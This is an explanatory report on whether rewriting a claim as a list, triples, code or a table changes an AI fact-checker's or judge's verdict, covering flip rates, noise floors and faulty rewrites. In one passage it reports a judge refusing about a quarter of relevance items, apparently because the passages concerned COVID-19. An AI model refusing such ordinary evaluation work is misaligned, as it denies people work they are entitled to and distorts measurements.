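# Whether rewriting a claim into a different format changes an AI verifier's verdict

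## What does it mean for a verifier's verdict to depend on format?

An AI verifier is a model that returns a verdict on a claim or an answer. Some verifiers are fact-checkers, which decide whether a claim is true or whether given evidence supports it. Others are judges, which are language models that grade an answer or pick the better of two. According to *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), judges have replaced human annotators in much of the evaluation of language models because they are cheap and, on average, close enough to human preferences.

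A verifier can receive the same fact as a sentence, a bullet list, a few lines of code or a row in a table. Its verdict depends on format if it changes when only the format changes.

### What a verifier takes in and returns

A verifier takes an instruction, a claim or answer, and sometimes evidence. One prompt in *Beyond Questions* (2026), a study of what language models know, contains all three. The instruction is to decide whether some passages entail a claim, contradict it or leave it open, and to choose the last option if the passages conflict. The claim comes next, written as a triple of subject, relation and object. The evidence comes last and consists of ten passages from Wikipedia or the wider web, each at most 500 characters long. The model returns a letter for its verdict, along with its reasoning.

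*Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) represents this kind of checking as a function, FC(c, S) → (l, E). The fact-checker takes a claim c and a set of sentences S, and returns a label l ("support", "refute" or "not enough information") and the subset E of sentences that justify it. The label describes how the claim relates to the evidence, so a false claim can be labelled "support" if the sentences in S are also false.

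A fact-checker can also work without evidence. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) defines a version of the task in which the model receives only the claim and must use what it learned in training to estimate the probability that the claim is true. In the paper's example, the claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris might score 0.98. Because the text of the claim is the only content the verifier gets, changing its format changes all of that content.

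The two kinds of checking are hard to separate in practice. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) compared models on the same claims with and without evidence. Every model beat chance from the claim alone, and adding the right evidence raised accuracy by up to 0.20. Deng and colleagues deleted the sentences that a fact-checker had cited and asked for the verdict again. A fact-checker that depended on those sentences would have switched to "not enough information", but off-the-shelf language models often kept their original verdict. Deng and colleagues conclude that such models rely more on what they learned in training than on the evidence provided.

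That makes format tests hard to interpret. If an experimenter turns the evidence for a well-known fact into a table and the verdict doesn't change, the verifier may have handled the table well, or it may never have used it.

A judge can score answers or compare them. The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) covers both with one formula, R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where J is the judge, the Cs are the candidate answers and R is the result. Given one candidate, the judge assesses it alone, usually with a score. Given two, it compares them. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) writes this comparison as a function that takes an instruction and two responses and returns the preferred response. Another survey, *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), describes how a judge can give answer A a 5 and answer B a 4, yet not reliably prefer A when comparing them directly. An effect of format on scores may therefore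 be larger, smaller or absent when the judge compares answers.

### One claim in five formats

A single example will serve throughout. As prose it reads:

> Marie Curie shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with Pierre Curie and Henri Becquerel.

As a bullet list:

> These people shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics:
> - Marie Curie
> - Pierre Curie
> - Henri Becquerel

As triples:

```
(Award_1, prize, Nobel Prize in Physics)
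(Award_1, year, 1903)
(Award_1, shared by, Marie Curie)
(Award_1, shared by, Pierre Curie)
(Award_1, shared by, Henri Becquerel)
```

As code, in the programming language Python:

```python
assert shared_prize(
    prize="Nobel Prize in Physics",
    year=1903,
    laureates=["Marie Curie", "Pierre Curie", "Henri Becquerel"],
)
```

And as a table row:

| Year | Prize | Shared by |
|---|---|---|
| 1903 | Nobel Prize in Physics | Marie Curie; Pierre Curie; Henri Becquerel |

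The claim is true. According to the official page *Nobel Prize in Physics 1903*, half the prize went to Becquerel and a quarter each to Pierre and Marie Curie. The sentence omits these shares, so the other four versions do too.

Converting the claim to triples takes the most work. The obvious attempt, (Marie Curie, award received, Nobel Prize in Physics), omits the year and the other two winners. A triple links only two things, and the W3C, which sets web standards, notes in its specification for triples that relations among more than two can be expressed only indirectly. Noy and Rector (2006), in *Defining N-ary Relations on the Semantic Web*, explain the usual solution, which is to create an extra item for the event and link each participant to it. Their example is a purchase, with separate links to the buyer, seller, object, price and purpose. For the prize, the extra item is "Award_1".

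Wikidata, a large public knowledge base, has another solution. It attaches extra details, or qualifiers, to a triple. Lih (2018), in *Wikidata in brief*, illustrates the idea with Marie Curie's other Nobel Prize, the one in chemistry, where the qualifier "point in time: 1911" supplies the year. In the notation that Falquet and Aljalbout (2026), in *Understanding Wikidata Qualifiers*, use, the physics prize could be written like this:

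```
(Marie Curie, award received, Nobel Prize in Physics)
  [point in time: 1903, together with: Pierre Curie,
   together with: Henri Becquerel]
```

Such details are common. Falquet and Aljalbout found that about a fifth of all Wikidata statements have at least one qualifier. So a claim seldom has one obvious triple version, and a careless choice can lose part of the meaning.

In the code version, the word "assert" makes the program stop with an error if what follows is false, which makes the snippet a claim. Without "assert", the snippet would only test whether the three shared the prize. In the table, the column headings express the relation that the verb expresses in the sentence. A language model usually receives such a table as a string of characters, with marks such as vertical bars between the cells, so the same table can be given to the model in several forms.

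All five versions aim to be meaning-preserving rewrites of one another, which is to say true in exactly the same circumstances.

### Four places where form can vary

Researchers who report that "format" affects a model may have changed quite different things.

| Where the form varies | An example with the Curie claim |
|---|---|
| The claim or answer | The sentence becomes a set of triples |
| The evidence | A paragraph about the 1903 prize becomes a table of winners and shares |
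| The instruction | "Is this statement factually correct?" becomes "Is the following statement accurate?" |
| The form of the verdict | A yes or no becomes a score from 1 to 5 |

Format dependence mainly concerns the claim and the evidence, because they contain the content the verifier must assess. However, much recent work measures the effects of the instruction and the form of the verdict.

The two instructions in the table come from *JudgeSense*. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave 25 judges 880 identical items under two differently worded instructions each. They also repeated an instruction unchanged to measure how often a judge's verdict changed anyway, and subtracted that. After this correction, rewording lowered agreement by an average of 18 percentage points when judges rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, and by about 6 points when they decided whether a statement was true. These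 results are about the wording of the instruction, not the format of the item being judged.

A verifier's verdict can depend on the form in which it is asked to answer. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) showed the model Gemma-3-12B two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake. The model rated their similarity 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) collected verdicts in five formats on 15,406 answers. When judges could only accept or reject, two or more answers tied for the top score on 77–78% of prompts, compared with 40–47% on a scale from 0 to 100. That difference comes largely from the scale, because a judge with only two labels cannot rank four answers even if it can tell them apart.

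These findings don't automatically apply to a rewritten claim. A new instruction may shift the question slightly, and Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge that they had to assume a given judge would treat "accurate" and "factually correct" as equivalent. A new verdict form changes the answers the judge can choose from. Turning the Curie sentence into a table does neither, but it gives the verifier a different text to interpret. A judge could give consistent verdicts under reworded instructions and still misread the table, or the reverse.

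Two prompts that differ in format may also differ in content, so comparing them does not always isolate the effect of format. *Beyond Questions* has a second prompt that presents the evidence as a list of triples instead of passages. The triples come from the model under test, while the passages come from Wikipedia and the web. If verdicts under the two prompts differed, the cause could be the content of the evidence as easily as its form.

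### Which verdicts should stay the same

If two versions of a claim are true in exactly the same circumstances, a verifier should give both the same verdict, whether it is judging if the claim is true or if a given piece of evidence supports it. But a verifier may change its verdict even on identical input, so a change of format has an effect only if verdicts change more often than they do when the same input is repeated.

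This requires a verifier to be consistent, which is separate from being right. A fact-checker that rejected the Curie claim in all five formats would be consistent even though it was wrong about the prize.

People seem to meet the standard fairly easily, at least for small changes. In *When Format Changes Meaning*, Kang, Baek and colleagues (2025) gave three graduate-level participants a set of true-or-false questions in eight layouts that differed only in spacing and capital letters. One participant never changed an answer between layouts, and another did so on 1.3% of the questions. The third changed answers on 16%, but was even less consistent (24%) when shown the same layout eight times, which points to lapses of attention. The sample was very small, and the participants did not check any Python.

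Readability is different because it depends on presentation. A reader can pick out the three names at a glance in the bullet list but not in the triples, so a judge rating clarity may properly score the list higher. It may also mark down a bulleted summary whose sentences no longer connect, or a paragraph where the user asked for a table.

Many judging prompts mix correctness with clarity. When Gondara and colleagues had judges score answers one at a time, the prompt named helpfulness, correctness, completeness and clarity together. Suppose an answer to such a prompt scores 3 as a paragraph and 4 as a list. The extra point may be a fair reward for clarity, or the judge may have treated the same facts as more correct because they were bulleted. Only the second is a mistake, and we can't tell from the score alone which happened.

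### Early work on consistency

Researchers studied the general problem well before AI judges became common, using models that are now old. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) wrote 328 phrasings of 38 relations and had models fill in the missing word, such as after "Seinfeld premiered on" and "Seinfeld originally aired on". BERT and similar models gave matching answers for only about 50% to 61% of pairs of phrasings. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) kept the wording fixed and varied the capitals, spacing, separators and item numbering of the prompt template. The often-cited result, a 76-percentage-point difference in LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy between equivalent templates, is the maximum they found. The median gap was 7.5 points with ten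 templates sampled per task, and 6.4 points for GPT-3.5 across a larger set. Kang and colleagues later found that GPT-4o was more consistent than most of the smaller models they tested, but it still changed some answers when spacing or capitals changed. All three studies tested models on question answering or other ordinary tasks, and none rewrote a claim as a list, a triple or a table. Their results give reason to suspect that verifiers depend on format, but are a poor guide to how much today's verifiers do.

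## How can a format effect be told apart from a verifier's own noise?

Suppose an AI verifier judges 1,000 claims as sentences and then as table rows, and 80 of its verdicts differ. Some of those verdicts might have differed even if the verifier had seen the sentences twice. Others might differ because a reply was unreadable or someone made a mistake when writing the tables. To measure the effect of the format, an experimenter has to separate it from these other causes.

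### Counting changed verdicts

The simplest measure is the flip rate, the share of items whose verdict differs between two presentations. Here it is 80 out of 1,000, or 8%.

Pairwise consistency is the share of pairs of versions that get the same verdict. With two formats, it is 1 minus the flip rate, or 92%. With more formats, it is the average over all pairs. Setwise consistency is stricter because it counts an item only if every version gets the same verdict.

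Pairwise and setwise consistency can differ widely for the same verdicts. The five versions of the Curie claim form ten pairs. If a verifier accepts four versions and rejects the table, four of the ten pairs disagree, so pairwise consistency for that claim is 60% but setwise consistency is zero. Adding a format can never raise setwise consistency and will often lower it, so a setwise figure for five formats isn't comparable with one for twelve.

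A verifier can also score well on all of these measures by giving nearly every claim the same verdict. One that returned "true" at random 95% of the time would give matching verdicts on 90.5% of pairs (0.95² + 0.05²). For this reason, Bellibatlu and colleagues report Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance, alongside raw agreement.

### Measuring the noise floor

The noise floor is how often a verifier changes its verdict when run again on exactly the same input. Language models normally pick each word partly at random. Setting a model's "temperature" to zero makes it pick the most probable word every time, which should make its verdicts repeatable.

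A verifier can give different verdicts on the same input even at temperature zero. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) ran four judges ten times each on the same comparisons, at temperature zero and with the model version fixed. The judges, all since superseded, compared answers from ten models with a reference answer. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 user prompts, two runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 disagreed on 0.13% of comparisons, compared with 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On another set, AlpacaEval 2, Sonnet 4.5 reached 9.7%. If 8% of verdicts changed when sentences were rewritten as tables, that would be far above Haiku 4.5's noise on Arena-Hard but below Sonnet 4.5's on AlpacaEval 2.

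Ayyagari did not establish the cause but suspects it is the way cloud servers process many requests together. This can change how the servers round numbers or which parts of a model they use. The true noise may be somewhat higher than these figures, because the servers may sometimes have returned a stored reply instead of running the judge again.

The noise is also concentrated in a minority of items. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 87.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. On the other 12.5%, which were probably close calls, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. A format test therefore has to measure its noise floor on the same claims it reformats, since harder claims would have a higher floor. Repeating each claim once can give a fair estimate of the average noise, but it doesn't reliably show whether any one claim is stable, because a claim with a 40% chance of changing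 will look stable 60% of the time. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs.

Most of this noise cancels out in averages. Thousands of individual verdicts varied between runs of the same judge, but no model's overall win or loss against the reference answer changed. A verifier's total score can therefore stay the same in two formats while many of its verdicts change, so a test of format dependence needs to compare verdicts claim by claim.

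### Subtracting the noise

JudgeSense, the test of reworded instructions by Bellibatlu and colleagues, corrects for noise by subtraction. Its Judge Sensitivity Score (JSS) is a judge's agreement with itself across two wordings, and the corrected score is:

> ΔJSS = agreement across wordings − agreement on exact repeats

If a judge agrees with itself on 89% of items across wordings and 96% on exact repeats, rewording lowers its agreement by 7 percentage points (0.89 − 0.96 = −0.07). The raw score alone would suggest that rewording changed 11% of verdicts, but 4% change even when the wording stays the same.

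The same calculation works for formats. Suppose a verifier calls a claim true with probability p when it sees a sentence and q when it sees a table. The chance that the two verdicts agree is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). The chance that two verdicts on the sentence agree is p² + (1 − p)², and for two verdicts on the table it is q² + (1 − q)². Subtracting the average of these last two from the first leaves

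> ΔJSS = −(p − q)²

Bellibatlu and colleagues give a general version of this formula for any number of labels. The expected loss is zero only if the format leaves the verifier's probabilities unchanged. Because the loss is the square of the shift, a small average loss is hard to interpret. An average of 0.01 could mean that the table lowered the probability of "true" by 10 percentage points on every claim, or that it completely reversed the verdict on 1% of claims and left the rest unchanged.

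The correction is misleading when a verifier often disagrees with itself. If a verifier answers "true" half the time, a format change can't move that rate by more than 50 percentage points, so the loss on that claim can't exceed 0.25. More generally, if R is the average agreement on repeats, the loss for true-or-false verdicts is at most 2R − 1. That maximum is 0.92 when R is 0.96, but only 0.20 when R is 0.60. In the second case, a loss near zero is weak evidence of stability, because agreement on repeats is too low for a format change to reduce it much.

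Bellibatlu and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 looked less sensitive to wording in a setting where it had become less reliable. They ran it once through direct requests and once inside an agent harness, software that gave it the items in batches of fifty. When the task was to decide whether statements were true, its agreement across wordings was 0.956 with direct requests and 0.900 in the harness. Its agreement on repeats fell further, from 1.000 to 0.910, so the measured loss from rewording, which is the difference between the two scores, shrank from 0.044 to 0.010.

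They therefore don't interpret any result where agreement on repeats is below 0.90. A drawback of this rule is that it selects results using one of the two numbers used to calculate them. They report that including the excluded results lowers the largest average loss in the study from 0.181 to 0.158 and doesn't change the conclusions.

### What JudgeSense measured

The 25 judges came from eight developers, not including OpenAI, and the 880 items covered four tasks:

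| Task | What the judge decided | Items | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | How well a summary holds together, from 1 to 5 | 250 | 0.181 |
| Factuality | Whether a statement is true | 250 | 0.057 |
| Preference | Which of two responses is better | 130 | 0.045 |
| Relevance | Which of two passages better answers a query | 250 | 0.034 |

Models from one developer tend to behave alike, so 25 judges are not 25 independent pieces of evidence. After accounting for this, Bellibatlu and colleagues conclude that the losses on coherence and factuality exceed 0.02, the smallest loss they count as meaningful, but they can't conclude this for preference or relevance. They chose the 0.02 threshold after seeing the first judge's results, which makes it less convincing than one fixed in advance.

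The large loss on coherence comes mainly from the five-point scale, which gives a judge more ways to be inconsistent. Merging the ratings into "high" and "low" reduced the loss from 0.181 to 0.074, not much more than the loss on factuality. The same problem would arise in a format test that compared a judge's scores with a fact-checker's yes-or-no verdicts.

On the factuality task, which is the closest to fact-checking, the loss ranged from 0.012 to 0.140 among judges that passed the 0.90 rule for agreement on repeats. Some of the smaller losses are uncertain. Across all tasks, 87 combinations of judge and task passed the rule, but in 36 of them the test was too small to reliably detect a loss of the size it found.

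All these losses come from rewording the instruction, not from changing the format of a claim. Some of the loss may also reflect small differences in meaning, since nobody has independently confirmed that the two instructions in each of the forty pairs require the same judgement.

JudgeSense also shows how a consistency test can go wrong. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew the first version after reviewers found serious faults. Its 75 items were written into the code, although the paper described them as coming from established benchmarks. In every comparison the correct answer came first, so a judge that always chose A got a perfect score. One factuality instruction asked whether a response contained errors, which reversed the meaning of "yes", so the test recorded judges as contradicting themselves when they answered both versions correctly. This last fault produced nearly the same flip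 rate in every judge. Judges differ, so a flip rate that hardly varies between them probably comes from the test.

### What changed verdicts reveal about errors

The analysis so far has not used the correct verdicts, but the flip rate is related to accuracy. The relation is easy to work out when the only possible verdicts are "true" and "false".

Let e₁ be the share of claims a verifier gets wrong as sentences and e₂ the share it gets wrong as tables. If the two versions of a claim mean the same thing, they have the same correct verdict. The verifier's two verdicts can then differ only if one is right and the other is wrong. Let b be the share of claims it gets wrong both times. The flip rate f is

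> f = e₁ + e₂ − 2b

The flip rate is highest when the errors never overlap, so that b = 0 and f = e₁ + e₂. It is lowest when they overlap as much as possible, which gives f = |e₁ − e₂|. So

> |e₁ − e₂| ≤ f ≤ e₁ + e₂

as long as e₁ + e₂ is no more than 1. (Above that, some errors have to overlap, and the upper limit becomes 2 − e₁ − e₂.)

A verifier that is 90% accurate in both formats gets 10 out of 100 claims wrong as sentences and 10 wrong as tables. The number of verdicts that change between formats can range from 0, if the same 10 claims are wrong in both, to 20, if the two sets of errors don't overlap. A study that reports only accuracy can therefore miss a great deal of format dependence.

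Rearranging the formula gives the average error rate:

> (e₁ + e₂)/2 = f/2 + b

Since b can't be negative, the average error is at least f/2. The fact-checker that changed 80 verdicts out of 1,000 must be wrong at least 4% of the time on average, whichever claims are true. The minimum also holds with a third label, such as "not enough information", because two different verdicts can't both be correct.

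This bound uses the raw flip rate, without subtracting noise, because a verdict that changes at random is still wrong on one of the two occasions. Noise matters when the question is what caused the change.

The bound assumes that both versions of a claim have the same correct verdict. If rewriting changed the correct verdict on a share d of the claims, some of the flips may be right, and the guaranteed minimum average error drops from f/2 to (f − d)/2, where f is the flip rate. With f at 8% and d at 3%, the minimum falls from 4% to 2.5%. The bound also means little for matters of taste, where neither of two differing verdicts has to be wrong.

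A consistent verifier can still be wrong, so the rate at which its verdicts change sets only a minimum on its error rate. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most accurate judge on factuality in the study by Bellibatlu and colleagues, changed its verdict on 2.4% of statements when the instruction changed, which implies an error rate of at least 1.2%. Its accuracy was 96%, so its actual error rate was about 4%.

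### Testing relations between verdicts

Software engineers have used a similar idea, called metamorphic testing, since 1998. They check whether inputs related in a known way produce outputs related in the expected way. For example, a number and its negative should have the same square, so a program that returns different squares for 7 and −7 has a fault, even if the tester doesn't know what 7² is (Terragni, 2026, *From Untestable to Testable*). For an AI verifier, the expected relation could be that a sentence and a table that preserves its meaning get the same verdict.

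*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) collects 191 such relations from earlier research, several of them about detecting fake news. One is that the same text should get the same verdict twice, which tests the noise floor. Another, useful for bullet lists, is that when a false text is split into parts, the verifier should judge at least one part false. If a verifier rejects the Curie sentence but accepts three separate claims that Marie Curie, Pierre Curie and Becquerel each shared the 1903 prize, its verdicts contradict each other, even though no two of those claims are equivalent.

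They then built a tool, LLMorph, that applies 36 of the relations automatically, and ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2. Unlike JudgeSense, LLMorph keeps the instruction fixed and changes only the text the model has to assess, which is the right design for testing claims in different formats. In one case, GPT-4 was asked whether one sentence followed from another, and a paraphrase changed its answer from "neutral" to "entailment".

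On average, the models broke 18% of the expected relations. The relations included typos, deleted characters and added negations, and the tasks ranged from question answering to sentiment analysis, so this figure doesn't estimate format dependence. The researchers also examined 937 of the apparent failures by hand, and according to Terragni, only about 62% were real. In other cases the rewriting had changed the meaning, both outputs were acceptable, or the program had compared them incorrectly. A test of tables or triples that relied on automatic rewriting could easily have a similar share of false alarms, and would need the same kind of manual check.

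How a change to a text should affect its score depends on what the judge assesses. Ludwick and Hsiao (2026) point out that formatting should make no difference to a judge of faithfulness, which checks a summary against its source, but may properly affect a judge of professionalism. Their system, SANE, has an AI agent read a judge's description and devise suitable tests. The tests also allow for noise. Adding insults to a text, for example, should not lower its toxicity score by more than a small tolerance.

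Before using a test, SANE checks that the expected relation fits the judge's purpose, that the new text contains the intended change, and that the relation applies to that particular text. Only 57% of the potential tests passed all three checks, and the most common reason for failure was that the text didn't contain the intended change. For faithfulness, the remaining tests ranked 11 judges in much the same order as human-labelled data did, with a correlation of 0.85. Tests from the Judge Reliability Harness, an older tool with a fixed set of changes, had a correlation of only 0.10.

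Even so, SANE may count noise as a fault. Ludwick and Hsiao ran each judge once per input and counted a group of tests as finding a fault if any test in it failed. If noise alone exceeded the tolerance in 5% of tests, about 40% of groups of ten would contain at least one failure. The tolerance needs to be based on repeated runs of the judge being tested, especially since noise varies so much between judges.

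### Unreadable answers

An apparent change in verdict may be a parsing failure. Most experiments use a program to extract a label from the verifier's reply, and if the reply has no label in the expected form, the program may count it as a disagreement.

Refusals and unreadable replies explain the largest apparent loss on relevance in JudgeSense. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to lose 0.158 when the instruction changed, but 249 of its 1,000 replies were refusals, probably because the passages were about COVID-19, and another 168 contained no readable label. Unreadable replies were almost three times as common under one wording as under the other. When Bellibatlu and colleagues looked only at items that all three Anthropic judges had answered under both wordings, Sonnet's loss disappeared. They treat that result with caution too, because the wording may have influenced which items a judge answered.

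In an early trial by Ayyagari, about 24% of replies from Gemini 2.5 Pro had no readable verdict. Many hit the length limit before reaching the verdict at the end. Requiring the model to fill in a fixed form with an explanation and a verdict solved the problem almost entirely.

Changing the input can by itself cause unreadable replies. Liu and Meng (2026), in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, gave five small models prompts that asked for a single label or choice, then rewritten versions of those prompts. The models often answered the rewritten prompts in conversational prose. About 78% of those answers did not contain the correct label, so a program looking for an exact match would have misjudged many of them. A verifier that receives a claim as Python might likewise comment on the code instead of returning "true" or "false". That is a failure for anyone relying on the verifier, but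 it doesn't show that the verifier is less likely to judge the claim true. A format test should therefore count refusals and unreadable replies separately for each format.

### Rigid scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the sensitivity reported in earlier studies came from scoring methods like these. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. Under a traditional method, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options, Gemma 2's accuracy on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When a language model instead read each answer and judged whether it matched the correct one, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points.

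The finding is a good reason to distrust the most dramatic figures from older research, but it concerns average accuracy, which can stay constant while individual answers change. Human annotators checked 50 questions from each benchmark and found that on 73% of them, the model's answers were either right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12. Hua and colleagues take this as evidence that templates have little effect. On the other 27%, though, at least one template changed whether the answer was right. A comparison of 12 templates is bound to find more changes than a comparison of two, and without repeating identical prompts we can't tell how many of the changes are noise.

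Bellibatlu and colleagues respond that the argument leaves out how stable the judge is, which researchers need to know if they rely on it to remove the effects of rigid scoring. They add that their judges choose from a small set of labels, so differences in phrasing can't be mistaken for differences in the answer. Their response is largely convincing, though JudgeSense counts unreadable replies as disagreements, which could inflate some results, particularly on relevance. On coherence, where the loss was largest, no judge gave unreadable replies more than 0.8% of the time, so rigid scoring can't explain the loss of 0.181.

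### Broken test items

Faulty test items can create an effect that passes every statistical check. In *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, Ballı (2026) describes such a case from his own research. He asked judges to choose between a factual answer and a false one written by a language model. One judge, GLM, chose correctly 96% of the time in English but only 64% in Turkish.

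The result appeared with 50 items and again with 500, but it came from a setting in his software that limited both the judges' verdicts and one model's false answers to five tokens (words or parts of words). Most of those false answers were only the start of a polite opening, such as "Of course", and 12% were copies of the factual answer, which made the question impossible. When he had a different model write the false answers, GLM's accuracy rose to 100%, which seemed to show that the judge had trouble with one particular writer. He found the problem by reading the items. After he raised the limit, GLM scored 100% on the new items and the gap vanished.

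The fault also distorted a measurement of format. Ballı showed judges the same factual answer as plain text and as a Markdown bullet, and asked which was more faithful. With answers of one or two words, DeepSeek chose the bullet 24% of the time in English and 43% in Turkish. With Turkish answers of 16 words or more, it chose the bullet 81% of the time, while GLM's rate fell from about 90% to 65%. By making the Turkish answers very short, the fault hid a possible reversal in DeepSeek's preference. Length may not fully explain these changes, because the long answers came from a different model. Ballı also showed the two versions in a fixed order, so a preference for one position could have affected the percentages.

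The same thing could happen in a test of claims. If the program that writes the tables drops a column, or the model that writes the triples stops early, the verdicts will change because content is missing, and a larger sample will only make the false result look more certain. Rewriting by a fixed rule is easier to check, because a program can compare the result with the original. Ballı tried this on 50 sentences after a script that was supposed to change a number in each had left 20 unchanged, and a simple comparison caught all 20. When a language model does the rewriting, someone has to read the results. If 30% of the items are faulty, reading 13 chosen at random gives a 99% chance of finding at least one. If 10% are faulty, the same chance requires reading 44.

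## When does rewriting change the claim itself?

The sentence "Marie Curie was the sole winner of the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics" is false, because she shared the prize. A program that converts sentences into triples might reduce it to (Marie Curie, award received, Nobel Prize in Physics), which is true. A fact-checker should therefore change its verdict, rejecting the sentence and accepting the triple. If it rejects both, it looks consistent but is wrong about the triple.

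A test of format dependence that included this pair would count the correct response as a fault and the mistake as a success. To avoid that, the tester has to know whether each rewrite preserved the claim's meaning and, if not, how it changed.

The triple is weaker than the sentence, meaning that the sentence implies the triple but not the reverse. Weakening a claim can make a false claim true but can't make a true one false. Strengthening a claim, for instance by deleting "may", can only make a true claim false. Dropping a detail from a negated claim strengthens it instead of weakening it. For example, "Marie Curie did not win the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1911" is true, since her 1911 prize was for chemistry, but it is false without the date.

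These rules help explain why verdicts change. If nearly all the changed verdicts on a set of positive statements go from "false" to "true" when the statements are rewritten as triples, lost details are a likely cause.

### What rewriting drops and adds

| Detail lost | Original claim | What may remain | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sole" or "only" | Marie Curie was the sole winner of the 1903 physics prize. | Marie Curie won the 1903 physics prize. | False → true |
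| Date | Marie Curie did not win the physics prize in 1911. | Marie Curie did not win the physics prize. | True → false |
| Quantifier | Every winner of the 1903 physics prize was a Curie. | A winner of the 1903 physics prize was a Curie. | False → true |
| Negation | Becquerel did not win the 1911 chemistry prize. | (Becquerel, won, 1911 chemistry prize) | True → false |
| Hedge | Smokers may develop lung cancer. | (smokers, develop, lung cancer) | True → false |
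| Causal link | Marie Curie won the chemistry prize because she had won the physics prize. | Marie Curie won the physics prize. She won the chemistry prize. | False → true |

Triples are the format most likely to change a claim because they have the fewest places to put information. A date, a "may" or a "not" is lost unless it goes into the relation, a qualifier or an extra item. A bullet list can keep the wording of each item but tends to lose the words that connect them, such as "because", "although" and "before".

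Moving "only" can change a claim as much as adding or removing it. "Marie Curie shared only her physics prize" is true, because she won the chemistry prize alone, but "Only Marie Curie won the 1903 physics prize" is false, because she shared it. A writer who turns a claim into code or a logical formula has to choose what "only" applies to, and the wrong choice produces a well-formed statement of a different claim.

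Formats can also add meaning. If the Python version of the Curie claim tested whether the list of winners equalled three names, it would rule out a fourth winner, whereas the original sentence only suggests that there wasn't one. An empty table cell could mean "no", "unknown" or "not applicable", and a missing triple is ambiguous in the same way. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, point out that methods which search a knowledge graph for support often treat a missing connection as evidence against a claim, although the graph may be incomplete.

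To verbalize a triple, or turn it into a sentence, a model has to choose a tense. Given (Marie Curie, employer, University of Paris), it could write that she "worked at" the university, which is true, or that she "works at" it, which is false.

Researchers make such changes unintentionally. *OMNIA* (Ieng, Sahri and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for filling gaps in knowledge graphs and illustrates it with triples that GPT-4 extracted from statements about COVID-19. One statement was that remdesivir and chloroquine inhibit the virus "in vitro", meaning in laboratory tests outside the body. The resulting triple, (chloroquine, inhibits, 2019-ncov), omits that limit. The paper also presents (chloroquine, treats, sars-cov-2) as a fact that follows from a statement that the US drug regulator had approved the drug for emergency use. It doesn't follow, because a regulator can authorize a drug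 in an emergency before anyone knows whether it works.

### Literal truth and what readers infer

A rewrite can preserve a claim's truth and still change what readers take from it. Drawing on work by Chan and colleagues, Kekatos and colleagues distinguish between whether a claim follows from the facts and whether it misleads, which depends on what readers infer beyond its literal meaning. They warn that splitting a claim or translating it into logic may preserve whether it follows from the facts but change whether it misleads.

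"Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize" is literally true, but many readers would infer that she won exactly one, when she won two. In a table with a column for the number of Nobel Prizes, the same claim could become a "1", which is false because the table makes the count part of the claim, while the sentence only suggested it.

Putting a claim in a list can have the opposite effect. "Marie Curie won the 1903 physics prize" suggests, on its own, that nobody shared the prize. The line loses that implication when it appears beside matching lines for Pierre Curie and Becquerel, although its literal meaning stays the same.

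Whether a verifier should respond to that difference depends on its task. The verdict should stay the same if the task is to judge whether a claim is literally true, but it may properly change if the task is to judge whether the claim is misleading. Kekatos and colleagues note that identifying claims that are technically true but misleading is part of a professional fact-checker's job. A prompt that asks only whether a claim is "accurate" doesn't specify which standard to apply, so a verifier could apply the literal standard to a triple and the broader one to a sentence, and it would be hard to call either verdict wrong.

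Translating a claim into logic adds another risk, because a language model may mistranslate it. A program can then prove the formula without showing that the original claim is true, which produces what Kekatos and colleagues call a "confidently wrong certificate". Researchers have measured this problem in legal reasoning, but the survey, which covers 121 works up to August 2026, found no equivalent study for fact-checking.

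### How often models alter a claim

Ieng and colleagues measured how often a model changes a triple's meaning when turning it into a sentence. They used a simple prompt to have the model convert 500 candidate triples, some true and some false, from a dataset derived from Wikidata. The model preserved the meaning of 462 triples and altered the other 38, or about 8%.

The main problem was that the model tended to turn false triples into sentences that seemed true. All 500 sentences kept the meaning of the original triples when a second prompt instructed the model to convert each triple as it stood, valid or not, and to avoid negative constructions.

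An 8% error rate in rewriting is enough to invalidate a format test. If a verifier changed its verdict on 8% of claims between triples and sentences, the sentences whose meaning was altered could account for almost all of the changes. The errors also bias the result in one direction, because a rewriting model that corrects false claims will make the verifier look more lenient towards sentences than it is.

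The perfect score is encouraging but comes from one dataset. Even there, with no errors found in 500 attempts, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. Ieng and colleagues also don't say who or what judged whether the meaning stayed the same.

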